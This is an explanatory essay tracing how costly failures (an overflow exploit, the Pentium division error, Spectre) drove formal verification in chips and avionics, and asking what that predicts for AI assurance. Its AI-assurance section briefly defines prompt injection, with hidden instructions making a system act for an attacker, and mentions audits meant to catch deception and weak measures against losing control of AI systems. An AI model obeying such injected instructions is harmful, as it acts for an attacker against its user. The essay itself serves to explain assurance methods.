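# How costly failures paid for formal verification, and what that predicts for AI assurance

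## What formal verification proves and what AI assurance means

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a system, usually a program or a chip design, meets a written requirement for every input the requirement covers. The first methods date from the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur worked out how to prove properties of very small programs with pen and paper. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces the development from those methods to tools that can analyse aircraft software of a few million lines. Makers of processors, aircraft and smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and move money) have all paid for such proofs, largely because a failure had cost somebody a great deal or clearly could.

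AI assurance is a newer and looser term than formal verification. It covers any method that produces evidence that an AI system behaves acceptably, and mathematical proof is so far a small part of it. Whether the history of formal verification predicts the future of AI assurance depends on what each kind of evidence can establish and on who would lose money without it.

### Testing and proof on one small function

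Suppose a bank's program lets a customer withdraw the same amount to several outside accounts at once. The customer enters a number of accounts, n, and an amount, a. The program looks up the balance, B, and then works through three steps:

1. Multiply n by a to get the total.
2. If the total is greater than B, reject the request.
3. Otherwise subtract the total from B and pay a into each of the n accounts.

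A program must never let a customer take out more than their balance. A tester tries three requests, each with a starting balance of 100. The program allows one payment of 30, leaving 70, and two payments of 50, leaving nothing. It rejects three payments of 40, which would total 120. All three results are correct, and the tester could add hundreds like them.

Computers, however, store numbers in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. The largest number that fits in 8 bits is 255, and on many machines a result of 256 wraps round to 0, as an old car's mileage counter does. If the customer asks for two payments of 128, the program stores the total as 0 instead of 256. Since 0 is not greater than 100, the request passes step 2, and the program subtracts 0 from the balance and pays out 256.

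With 8-bit numbers, a patient tester would still find this bug. For two payments from a balance of 100, the amounts from 128 to 178 break the rule, which is 51 of the 256 possible amounts. The tester could even try every input, and for a function with finitely many inputs that counts as a proof, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes. But Ethereum, the blockchain on which many smart contracts run, uses 256-bit numbers. There are still 51 bad amounts, but they are among roughly 10^77 possible ones, so random tests will almost certainly never hit one. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had such large numbers of inputs in mind when he wrote in *Structured programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

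In April 2018, attackers used two recipients and a very large amount to create tokens on an Ethereum contract called Beauty Ecosystem Coin, according to the US vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2018-10299* (2018). The security firm PeckShield, whose alert Vulners reproduces, gave 2^255 as an example of such an amount. The total for two recipients is then 2^256, which wraps to zero.

A proof treats n, a and B as symbols that stand for any values. It must show that n × a ≤ B whenever a request passes step 2. Step 2 guarantees only that the stored total, which is the remainder of n × a after division by 2^256, is at most B. This does not imply that n × a ≤ B, so the proof attempt fails, and an automatic tool will usually return a counterexample such as n = 2, a = 2^255. *The Bank*, a tutorial from Certora, a company that sells verification of smart contracts, gives a similar example in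 which the tool finds that a transfer near the largest storable number lowers the recipient's balance.

To fix this, we change step 2 so that the program rejects the request if a is greater than B divided by n, rounded down. (If n is 0, no money leaves.) Now every request that passes has a ≤ ⌊B/n⌋, and so n × a ≤ n × ⌊B/n⌋ ≤ B. This proof holds for every balance, amount and number of accounts. The multiplication can no longer wrap, because the product never exceeds B, which fits in a machine integer.

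The exact rule, "for all n, a and B, the money that leaves is at most B", is the specification, the precise written requirement that a proof is about. Many specifications are invariants, properties that must stay true after every step of a system, such as "the bank never owes more than it holds". To prove an invariant, Certora's tool checks that it is true when the program starts, then assumes that it is true before an arbitrary operation and shows that it is still true afterwards. The repaired function passes because a withdrawal lowers what the bank owes and what it holds by the same n × a. The faulty function fails because a bank that owed 1,000 and held 1,000 would, after the two payments of 128, still owe 1,000 but hold only 744.

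Real proofs run to thousands or millions of lines and can contain mistakes, so engineers pass them to a proof checker, a small program that confirms each step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its checker is called the kernel.

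### Three families of tools

Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide, for every program and without human help, whether the program is correct. Urban and Miné conclude that every tool must rely on human help, handle only some programs, or fail to confirm some correct ones.

Model checking gives up generality by working on a description of the system with a finite number of possible states. The engineer writes this description and a property that should hold, and the tool searches all reachable states for one that breaks the property. If it finds one, it prints an error trace, the sequence of steps that leads there. Learn TLA+'s *Conceptual Overview*, an introduction to one widely used modelling language, describes a different kind of withdrawal bug from the one above. Alice has 6 dollars and starts two transfers, of 3 and 4 dollars. Each transfer checks the balance and then subtracts.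 If both checks run before either subtraction, both transfers succeed and Alice ends with −1 dollars. Ordinary tests rarely catch this bug because it appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The model checker tries every order, from each of the 100 possible starting balances for two people with between 1 and 10 dollars each.

The search is automatic, but people must write a model that is faithful to the system and small enough to search, since the number of states explodes as the system grows. Finding no errors with two transfers does not prove that there are none with twenty, although the tutorial reports that most errors show up at very small sizes. Chips have finitely many states, which is one reason the method took hold at Intel, whose Pentium processor had divided some numbers incorrectly.

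Theorem proving keeps the generality but gives up automation. The user supplies the program, its specification, and a proof or at least hints that lead to one, and gets a theorem that holds for numbers of any size and runs of any length. People have to come up with the ideas, above all the invariants. In deductive verification, a lighter variant, a tool turns the annotated program into a list of logical conditions and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. Urban and Miné cite an account from the aircraft industry in which the solver proved 95% of the conditions and engineers had to guide the proofs of the rest. A more labour-intensive example is the proof of full correctness for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) recall in *The proof is in the spec* that this proof took experts years. AI systems that write proofs have since begun to cut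 that labour sharply.

Abstract interpretation gives up the third thing. The input is the program itself, with no annotations, and the tool looks for a fixed class of errors, such as arithmetic that overflows. Instead of exact values, it tracks a rough description, such as the range of each variable, that is certain to include everything the program could do. If even this description contains no error, the program has none of that class. But the tool can raise false alarms, as it might on the repaired withdrawal function. With 8-bit numbers, n and a can each be as large as 255, so a tool that tracks only ranges computes that n × a could reach 65,025 and warns of an overflow. No overflow can occur, because a large n forces a small a, but the tool doesn't track that relationship. People have to sort through such alarms, while the tool's designers do the rest of the work in advance. Astrée,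 an analyser used on aircraft software, has abstractions tailored to the job and handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

### What a proof leaves uncovered

A bank could run the repaired, proven function and still lose its customers' money. The property "no customer takes out more than their balance" holds for a function that rejects every request, and for one that lets a stranger withdraw a customer's full balance. To rule out the first, engineers also require that something good eventually happens. The guide *Formal verification of smart contracts* gives the example that a contract must be able to pay users on request. To rule out the second, engineers need a rule about who may withdraw. *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, the manual for a verifier built into Solidity, the main smart-contract language, warns that a proof only compares the programmer's specification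 with the code.

Specifications also contain simple mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of mistake at least makes the statement impossible to prove. A premise that nothing can satisfy is worse, because any conclusion can be proved from it.

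*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) reports flaws in the proofs for a system that lets one computer convince others that it ran a program correctly. The system's developers had announced machine-checked proofs for 62 processor instructions. A copying error made one theorem assume that the same value was both 0 and 1, so the theorem proved nothing. Several others compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the rule for loading one. A standard test suite found a fault in a jump instruction, on inputs that the theorem's premises had excluded. In the end, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete, correct proofs. For the instruction with the contradictory premises, the underlying circuit was sound and only the proof was defective, but a buyer could not have told from the announcement whether the proof or the circuit was at fault.

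The second gap lies between the mathematical model and the machine. An engineer could prove the original, faulty withdrawal function correct using ordinary whole numbers, which never wrap. The proof is trivial because step 2 is then the rule itself, but the program still pays out 256 from a balance of 100. Urban and Miné mention the same problem with tools that use exact real numbers when the computer rounds. A model in which only one transfer runs at a time would also exclude what happened to Alice.

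A formal proof doesn't cover the parts of a system that nobody modelled. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an AI agent that attacked a verified compression program with more than 105 million automatically generated tests. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code. But the agent crashed the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and found a memory overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which every compiled Lean program depends. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports a similar pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. It found no faults in the verified parts, and most of the faults were in the unverified last step, which prints the machine instructions. In both cases the proofs held wherever engineers had applied them, so the first thing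 to ask about a "verified" product is which parts the proofs cover.

The software that checks proofs can itself be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel lacked one check and a slightly outdated second checker lacked a different one. He and his colleagues had a fix an hour after the report. Brossard (2026) adds in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that affected proofs used as evidence for a regulator would carry no weight until someone rechecked them. Lean has since gained a kernel with its own consistency proof, but that proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and de Moura (2026) concedes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that bugs could remain in the compiler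 underneath. What must still be taken on trust is very small compared with the other gaps.

### AI assurance

DSIT, the British ministry for science and technology, describes AI assurance as tools and techniques to measure, evaluate and communicate the risks that AI poses. Some authors draw the line more narrowly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for the examination of the technology and uses "assurance" for that plus the process that produced it. The broad sense is the useful one for asking who buys what, and it takes in these techniques:

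- In a capability evaluation, testers set a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, to measure what it is able to do.
- A behaviour evaluation measures what the model tends to do, for instance how often it invents a fact or goes along with a harmful request.
- Red-teamers play the attacker and look for inputs that make the system misbehave, among them prompt injection: instructions hidden in material the system reads, which make it act for an attacker and not for its user.
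- Auditors from outside the development team examine a system, or the company behind it, against a set of criteria.
- Runtime monitoring means that software or people watch the system while it is in use and flag or stop suspect actions.
- Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to find out why it produces the outputs it does.
- Proofs can cover a narrow property of the model itself, or the conventional software around it, such as a rule that no payment leaves without a person's approval.

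The evaluations and red-teaming are forms of testing and have the same limit. AI is also harder to test than the withdrawal function, because it can answer the same question differently and can change over time. For that reason, *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the British government's digital office, CDDO, tells departments to keep checking a system rather than show once that it works. Proof is difficult for AI because it needs a specification. The rule about withdrawals fits on one line, but nobody has written a comparable line for "gives sound medical advice" or "does not deceive its user".

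The amount of evidence can still vary widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels for audits of the leading AI companies. At the second level, auditors spend months with internal documents, partial access to the system's workings and staff interviews. At the fourth level, they verify continuously, with a full understanding of the company's hardware and governance, to catch a company that is trying to deceive them.

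### Who pays

Stronger evidence costs more money. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, cite an estimate that about 30% of a project's time may go into formalising the requirements before coding begins, although they think the investment pays off later. They also cite estimates that software failures cost the world more than €250 billion a year. Yet most software companies do not buy proofs. Managers buy them in restricted settings, where reliability matters enough that they will spend the time. Elsewhere, as the computing-risk expert Peter Neumann told a reporter, "There's no incentive to do it right."

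Much of the explanation may lie in who bears the €250 billion loss. A bank that must reimburse its customers for a faulty withdrawal function loses the money itself, so it has a strong reason to pay for the proof. If the function belongs to a developer who can walk away, the customers lose the money and the developer saves the price of the proof. The two cases differ only in loss share, which is the part of a failure's total cost that falls on the party who could have paid to prevent it.

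AI assurance already looks uneven. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, finds it most advanced in finance, the life sciences, and connected and autonomous vehicles, where outside checks were routine before AI arrived. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports that both supply and demand are held back in that market. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve AI companies on their plans for managing severe risks. Among the measures for treating those risks, the ones against losing control of an AI system scored lowest. The best company got 30% on them, and nine got 10% or less. A loss of control could hurt many people who are not customers of any of the twelve. Who pays for evidence that AI systems behave acceptably, and which failures do those buyers leave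 for others to bear?

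## The Pentium division error and the verification of chips

Intel released the Pentium, a processor for personal computers, in 1993. It divided faster than its predecessor, the 486, but gave wrong answers for a few pairs of numbers. After customers found out in late 1994, Intel set aside $475 million to replace the chips. Within five years the company was routinely using mathematical proof to check the arithmetic circuits of its processors. Intel could have paid to prevent the error, and it bore most of the cost.

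### How the Pentium divided

In long division you guess a digit, multiply, subtract and move on to the next digit. The 486 did this in binary and got one bit of the answer per step. The Pentium used the SRT method, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. The Pentium's version worked in base 4 and so produced two bits per step.

Each step starts with a divisor d and a partial remainder p, which is what is left of the number being divided. The circuit picks a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, then computes the next remainder as 4(p − qd). Negative digits let a later step correct a guess that was too high. Since the guess only has to be close, the circuit can look it up in a table using only the first seven bits of p and the first five bits of d. The first bit of d is always 1, so the table has 2^11, or 2,048, entries.

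The correction works only while p stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. If p is exactly 8d/3, subtracting 2d leaves 2d/3, and multiplying by 4 gives 8d/3 again. A remainder that starts in this range therefore stays in it as long as every digit is right. A property that every correct step preserves is called an invariant. If the circuit picks 0 when the correct digit is 2, the remainder leaves the range and no later digit can bring it back.

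Table entries beyond the limit are unreachable, and Intel filled them with 0. In the original Pentium, the boundary was too low in places, so some entries that should have held 2 also held 0.

The best-known failure is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The engineer Tim Coe found it by building a software model of the divider from other people's reports of wrong answers. The chip first scales both numbers by powers of 2 so that they lie between 1 and 2, which makes d about 1.4999995 and the first p about 1.0004. It then goes through these steps:

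| Step | Remainder p | Digit q | Next remainder, 4(p − qd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 | −1.9985 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 | −1.9942 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 | −1.9766 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 | −1.9065 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 | −1.6259 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 | −0.5036 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | 0 | −2.0143 |
| 8 | −2.0143 | −2 | 3.9427 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 0 (should be 2) | 15.7709, stored as −0.2291 |

In step 9, the remainder is still within the limit, which is just under 4 for this divisor. The circuit rounds p down to 3.875 to find its row in the table, but the entry there is one of the missing ones, so the circuit subtracts nothing. Multiplying the remainder by 4 gives 15.7709, but the register only holds numbers from −8 to 8, so the value wraps round to −0.2291. This has the same effect as subtracting 4 from the remainder before multiplying.

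Eight earlier steps had each multiplied the remainder by 4, so a loss of 4 at this point is a loss of 4/65,536 from the scaled starting number. The chip had scaled that number down by a factor of 4,194,304, so the loss from the original number was 4,194,304 × 4/65,536, or 256. The Pentium had in effect divided 4,195,579 instead of 4,195,835. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) gives the correct result as 1.333820449 and the Pentium's as 1.333739069. Anyone with a spreadsheet could multiply the Pentium's answer by 3,145,727 and see that the product was 256 too small.

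### Sixteen missing entries and a disputed cause

Such errors occurred in only about one in 9 billion divisions of random numbers because of another speed trick. The Pentium keeps the remainder as two numbers, a sum and a set of carries not yet added in. To find the row in the table, it adds only the top bits of the two, so the lookup can land one row too low. That is harmless if the table allows for it. In step 8 above, the exact remainder would have pointed to a row that holds −1, and the division would have come out right. The lookup instead landed one row lower, on −2, which was also a valid digit but sent the next remainder to the missing entry.

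Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table from the transistors of a faulty chip under a microscope. He found 16 missing entries, though Intel had reported five. By luck, the other choices in the table keep the remainder from reaching 11 of them, so only five can cause an error.

Shirriff also disputes Intel's explanation that a script left out a few entries when copying the finished table into the chip. He found that the faulty boundary closely follows the line p = 8d/3 lowered by 1/8, the height of one row. Designers have to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8 because lookups can land one row low, but the top boundary has to stay where it is. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had suspected from the pattern of wrong answers alone that the top boundary was lowered by mistake. A copying error would be unlikely to follow a sloping line across the table,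 so the evidence from the chip favours Shirriff's account.

Intel's tests missed the error for reasons that apply to testing in general. As Pratt points out, engineers do not write a test for an entry they believe is unreachable. The Pentium had a circuit that checked this table by computing a checksum of its contents. The check confirmed that the table held the intended values, but those values were wrong. The corrected chip has 2 in all the unused entries, which removed the faulty boundary and made the table's circuit about a third smaller.

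### How a rare error came to cost $475 million

Intel's own engineers found the error in May or June 1994 and corrected the design for later chips without telling customers. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found it independently. He was summing the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, and on 4 October he noticed that a Pentium and a 486 gave different results. He traced the difference to 1/824,633,702,441 and spent two more weeks ruling out other causes, ending with a test on a display model in an office-supply shop. Six days after he contacted Intel's support line, he still had no answer. On 30 October he e-mailed about a dozen writers and magazines, and by late November the story was on CNN.

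Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. On 30 November it published a study based on random numbers and 1,000 divisions a day, and concluded that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years.

IBM, which sold computers with Pentium chips, published a very different estimate on 12 December and stopped shipping those computers. IBM Research (1994) argued that the numbers in real spreadsheets are not random. A divisor is dangerous if its binary form contains a long run of ones, and simple sums often produce such numbers. On a computer, 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly different from 3 and has the dangerous pattern. IBM assumed that one divisor in 1,000 was dangerous and that dividing by a dangerous one gave an error one time in 100,000, or one error in 100 million divisions overall. It also assumed that a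 user recalculates for 15 minutes a day at about 4,700 divisions per second. Such a user would do 4.2 million divisions a day and get one error every 24 days.

The trade analyst Linley Gwennap accepted that Intel's estimate of 27,000 years between errors might be too long but thought IBM's reasoning was plainly wrong. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, he objected that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, so IBM's figure required 4.2 million different numbers a day. He also noted that IBM sold PowerPC processors that competed with Intel's. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported tests by the magazine PC Week in which heavy users could encounter an error every 44 days. Nicely's view was closer to Intel's. Shirriff thinks that Nicely may be the only person who noticed the error in actual use.

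But the dispute over frequency did not decide what Intel had to pay. On 20 December the company apologised and offered a new chip to anyone who asked. Gwennap had expected the earlier, restricted offer to cost less than $10 million, and had called a full recall of the 4 to 5 million faulty chips impractical, at more than $1 billion. In January 1995 Intel announced a charge of $475 million, about 4% of its 1994 sales, which Tech Monitor reported as $11.5 billion. *Minor Chip Flaw Major Cost for Intel*, in The Moscow Times, reported that the charge covered expected replacements and the write-down of unsold faulty chips.

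The harm to users was probably a small fraction of that sum. Ken Shoemaker, an engineer on the Pentium, thought the outcry was so large because any owner could reproduce the error at home. In its 1994 annual report, Intel attributed the outcry to a change in its market, since computers had become consumer goods whose buyers expected more. In either case, Intel paid without a court order, to protect its reputation with buyers. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), an overview by an Intel engineer, cites an internal 2003 estimate that a similar error would cost $12 billion, because Intel was by then selling so many more chips.

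### What Intel and AMD did next

Researchers first asked whether existing tools would have caught the error. Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon University used binary decision diagrams, which store a logical function so compactly that a computer can check it for all inputs at once. The diagrams grow exponentially for a whole divider, so he checked a single step of the division. His specification required the next remainder to equal 4(p − qd), where p is the current remainder, q is the quotient digit chosen at that step, and d is the divisor. It also required that if p is between −8d/3 and 8d/3, the next remainder is too. Each step therefore keeps the remainder in the range that the next step assumes, so one proof about an arbitrary step covers all of them.

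Bryant (1996), in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, reports that the check passed with a correct table and failed when he set the five entries to 0. Each run took about 10 minutes on a workstation of the time. The experiment shows that computing power was no obstacle, but not that Intel's engineers would have thought of this check in 1992, since Bryant knew where to look and his circuit was a reconstruction based on Coe's model. With a similar method, he also generated the correct table from the specification in 12.5 minutes.

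*Word level model checking* (Clarke, Khaira and Zhao, 1996), presented at the same conference, describes a more general method. Earlier model checkers treated a circuit's signals as separate bits, which works for control logic but makes it awkward to state that one number is the product of two others. Word-level model checking represents a group of bits as an integer, so an engineer can write the specification as an equation between numbers.

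According to O'Leary, the new work at Intel began in early 1995, when the company formed a research group for formal verification. In 1995 and 1996 the group applied word-level model checking to parts of the floating-point unit (the circuit that handles numbers with fractions) of the next processor, the Pentium Pro. People still had to argue that the proofs of the parts added up to a proof of the whole. In 1997 another error came to light, in the Pentium Pro instruction that converts fractional numbers to integers. By 1998 the group had verified the whole unit, and this time a computer checked the argument that joined the parts.

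The method that did this combines symbolic trajectory evaluation with theorem proving. An ordinary simulator runs a circuit on zeros and ones, while symbolic trajectory evaluation runs it on variables and computes a formula for each output. For a one-bit adder with inputs x and y, the carry is "x and y" and the sum is "exactly one of x and y", so one run covers all four cases. This is automatic, but it takes too much computation for a circuit that multiplies two long numbers.

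Engineers therefore split the multiplier into stages. To compute A × B + C, the circuit breaks B into digits, multiplies A by each digit, adds up the partial products and finally adds C. Engineers use symbolic evaluation to prove that each stage works correctly. They then use a theorem prover to show by ordinary algebra that the stages together give A × B + C, just as 12 × 34 is 12 × 4 plus 12 × 30. Kaivola and Kohatsu's *Proof Engineering in the Large* describes how the same combination of methods was used to verify every division and square-root operation of the Pentium 4.

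John Harrison used theorem proving alone for the Itanium, another Intel processor. With a prover called HOL Light, he proved that its programs for division, square roots, logarithms and sines were correct. Rounding makes such proofs hard when the exact answer lies very close to the midpoint between two numbers that the chip can store. Harrison proved the general case by algebra, computed a list of these difficult inputs and had the prover check each one. Some of his proofs expand to about 100 million elementary steps and take hours to check. *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods* (Harrison, 2003) reports that the work uncovered several bugs and showed how to make some of the programs faster.

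Intel's competitor AMD also used formal verification, though it had not had a recall of its own. In 1995 J Moore, Matt Kaufmann and Tom Lynch used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that the division program of AMD's K5 processor rounds correctly. The K5 starts from an approximate reciprocal, refines it by repeated multiplication and then assembles the quotient. Because it does not use SRT, Bryant's check on a table would not have applied.

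Formal verification found only a small share of the bugs in Intel's Pentium 4. Harrison reports that designers introduced about 8,000 bugs while developing the chip and that Intel formally verified about 20% of the design. This verification found about 100 high-level logic bugs, several of which testing would probably have missed. But Schubert writes in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* that the main objective was to prove the design correct.

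Intel went further with the Core i7 processor. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel® Core™ i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes the verification of the execution cluster, the part of the chip that carries out all its elementary operations. Proof had mostly supplemented testing until then, but the team made it the main method and dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers keep adding tests until they have exercised every listed situation. Proof could replace this testing only because it also covered the control logic around the arithmetic.

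The verification took a lot of work, but Intel could spread that work across several chips. O'Leary counts more than 3,500 elementary operations and over a million lines of specifications and proof scripts. Many of the proofs were adapted from those for the Pentium 4. Engineers put the details that change from chip to chip, such as signal names and timing, in a separate layer. They also kept the proofs working while designers changed the circuit until a few weeks before manufacture.

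### Why proof suited arithmetic

Intel designed the chip, sold it under its own name and bore the cost of replacing it, so the costs of a verification team and a possible recall fell in the same budget. Bryant compared the two explicitly, writing that the decision to verify a component should rest largely on economic grounds and that $475 million would easily justify the cost of verifying many parts of the floating-point unit.

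Repair after sale was also expensive. Owners could not install a correction, because the Pentium's microcode, the low-level program that controls the chip, was fixed in the hardware. Gwennap estimated that each replacement would cost $150 to manufacture and $100 for shipping and service. Makers have since reduced this cost with microcode patches. The Pentium Pro accepted small patches through a feature Intel had originally added for testing. In late 2025 AMD confirmed that a random-number instruction on its Zen 5 processors could return zero and still report success, and it responded with microcode and firmware updates. Such patches weaken the financial case for formal proof when they can correct the fault, but microcode can change only part of what a chip does.

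Arithmetic also has an unusually good specification. The IEEE 754 standard of 1985 defines how computers store fractional numbers and requires the basic operations to return the exact result, rounded by a stated rule, so engineers did not have to decide what division should mean. O'Leary writes that for other parts of a processor the intended behaviour exists only in English text, tables and diagrams, and he calls clear specifications "more valuable than gold". Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) found bugs even in the official reference manual while testing their formal description of 3,155 instruction variants for Intel-compatible processors.

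### What existed before 1994

It is tempting to conclude that the Pentium error created chip verification. But most of the technical ideas are older:

- SRT division had a published theory, including the effect that Intel's table got wrong.
- Bryant notes that university prototypes of the tool he used had been available for more than five years by 1996.
- Mike Gordon had developed HOL, the ancestor of Harrison's prover, in the 1980s.
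- IBM had its own model checker, RuleBase, by 1993.
- From 1990 to 1994, Intel and an industry research consortium had funded university work on symbolic trajectory evaluation and on the diagrams behind word-level model checking.

Public agencies had also paid for part of this research. Clarke and Zhao had a working method by May 1995, months after the recall, with government grants that predated it (*Word Level Symbolic Model Checking*, 1995).

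The recall changed how Intel used formal methods. Bob Bentley, who worked on verification at Intel, recalled in 2012 that they suddenly gained traction after the division error and that management's message was "Don't ever let this happen again". McLellan (2019), in *JasperGold*, quotes him and describes the field before 1994 as mostly academic and able to handle only toy problems. O'Leary's dates fit this account, since the research group formed within months of the recall and production use began in 1999.

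This evidence comes mainly from people who worked in the field, and we can't observe what Intel would have done without the recall. Designs were also becoming much harder to test. Harrison reports that the number of bugs grew fourfold with each generation of processors, which would have pushed Intel towards better methods anyway.

Equivalence checking spread across the whole chip industry without a famous recall behind it. In this method, a tool proves that two versions of a circuit, such as the designer's description and the final arrangement of gates, behave identically. The first version serves as the specification for the second, so nobody has to write a separate one, and ordinary design engineers can run the tool. The recall probably explains when Intel began to prove its arithmetic correct and how much it spent, but having a ready-made specification better explains why that effort succeeded.

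### Spectre and the missing requirement

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that make a processor leak secrets even though it computes every result correctly. Such an attack uses the processor's habit of working ahead. Suppose a program holds a list of 10 items and checks that a requested position is at most 10 before reading it. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor learns to expect the check to pass.
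2. The attacker asks for a position far beyond the list, where a secret number is stored. The processor guesses that the check will pass and reads the secret before the check has finished.
3. Still working ahead, it uses the secret to choose which of 256 places in memory to read next, and it keeps a copy of that place in its cache, a small and fast memory.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the results. The copy in the cache remains.
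5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the secret.

The processor's manual defines what each instruction leaves in the registers and in memory, and in this attack all of those values are correct. The manual did not limit what an observer could learn from timing, so the processor could have been proven to satisfy the manual and the attack would still have worked. McLellan (2019), in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, notes that the weakness had been present in every modern processor for about 20 years. This omission was much larger than a missing table entry, because no tool could have flagged it until somebody wrote down the requirement.

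The costs were also distributed differently than in 1994. Processor makers did not recall their chips. They and operating system makers issued patches, some of which slowed computers down, so customers bore much of the loss.

Intel responded with more verification. By 2021 it had been formally verifying the execution clusters of nearly all its Core processors for two decades, according to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021). The paper reports that engineers used much the same tools and circuit models to check a new kind of property, whether data could leak, and found potential leaks in the execution cluster that nobody had known about.

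But checking the execution cluster does not cover the rest of the processor, including the prediction circuits that Spectre exploits. In May 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Branch Privilege Injection, an attack in the same family that lets an ordinary program on recent Intel processors read memory reserved for the operating system. Intel again issued a microcode update.

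## Aircraft certification and the proofs that replaced tests

Intel decided for itself how much evidence its processors needed, but aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator, because airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until it is certified. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. For the software on board, manufacturers normally satisfy the regulator by following DO-178, a standard written by committees of industry and government engineers. Manufacturers pay for the evidence before anything has failed because they cannot sell the aircraft without the certificate.

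### Levels, requirements and test coverage

DO-178 sorts software into five levels by the worst effect that a failure could have. The higher the level, the more thoroughly the manufacturer's tests must exercise the code:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and the separate effect of every condition |
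| B | Serious injuries or a large loss of safety margin | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | Every statement |
| D | Minor inconvenience | Requirements only, with no target for the code |
| E | None | Nothing |

*Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, puts Airbus's fly-by-wire software, which carries the pilots' commands to the control surfaces, at levels A to C. Maintenance software is usually at level D or E.

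Engineers refine the system requirements for the aircraft into high-level requirements for the program, and then into low-level requirements, which at Airbus describe single functions. Programmers write source code from the low-level requirements, and a compiler turns it into the executable code that runs on board. Reviewers must be able to trace every requirement to code and every piece of code to a requirement. Testers derive their cases from the requirements, never from the code, and include both normal and abnormal inputs.

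The coverage targets in the table are a check on the tests. If some code never runs during testing, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. The level A target is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose an alarm must sound if the aircraft is airborne and is either too slow or too steep. The three conditions have eight combinations, but MC/DC needs only four tests:

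1. Airborne, too slow, not too steep: the alarm sounds.
2. On the ground, too slow, not too steep: silence. Only "airborne" has changed since test 1, so that condition matters.
3. Airborne, not too slow, not too steep: silence. Compared with test 1, this shows that "too slow" matters.
4. Airborne, not too slow, too steep: the alarm sounds. Compared with test 3, this shows that "too steep" matters.

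An engineer has to do and document this for every decision in the program. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. Brahmi and colleagues put verification at about 70% of Airbus's development costs, a little over twice the rest, and say the share is growing.

The expensive regime seems to have worked. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors included engineers at Airbus and Dassault, wrote that no death had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since version B of the standard appeared in 1992. So aircraft makers had no equivalent of the Pentium recall to push them towards proof. They were looking for a cheaper way to produce evidence they already had to provide.

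### Airbus replaces unit tests

Airbus began to move formal tools from its research projects to its software teams in 2001. The first to replace tests was Caveat, a program prover that Airbus used from 2002 on software for the A380 airliner. It took the place of unit testing, in which engineers run each function separately on chosen inputs. Airbus calls the replacement unit proof, and it works in three steps:

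1. While designing the software, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract in formal logic. The contract has a precondition, which says what inputs the function may expect, and a postcondition, which says what the output must be.
2. A programmer writes the function in C.
3. An engineer gives the contract and the code to the prover, which tries to show that the code meets the contract for every allowed input. People finish the proofs that the tool cannot.

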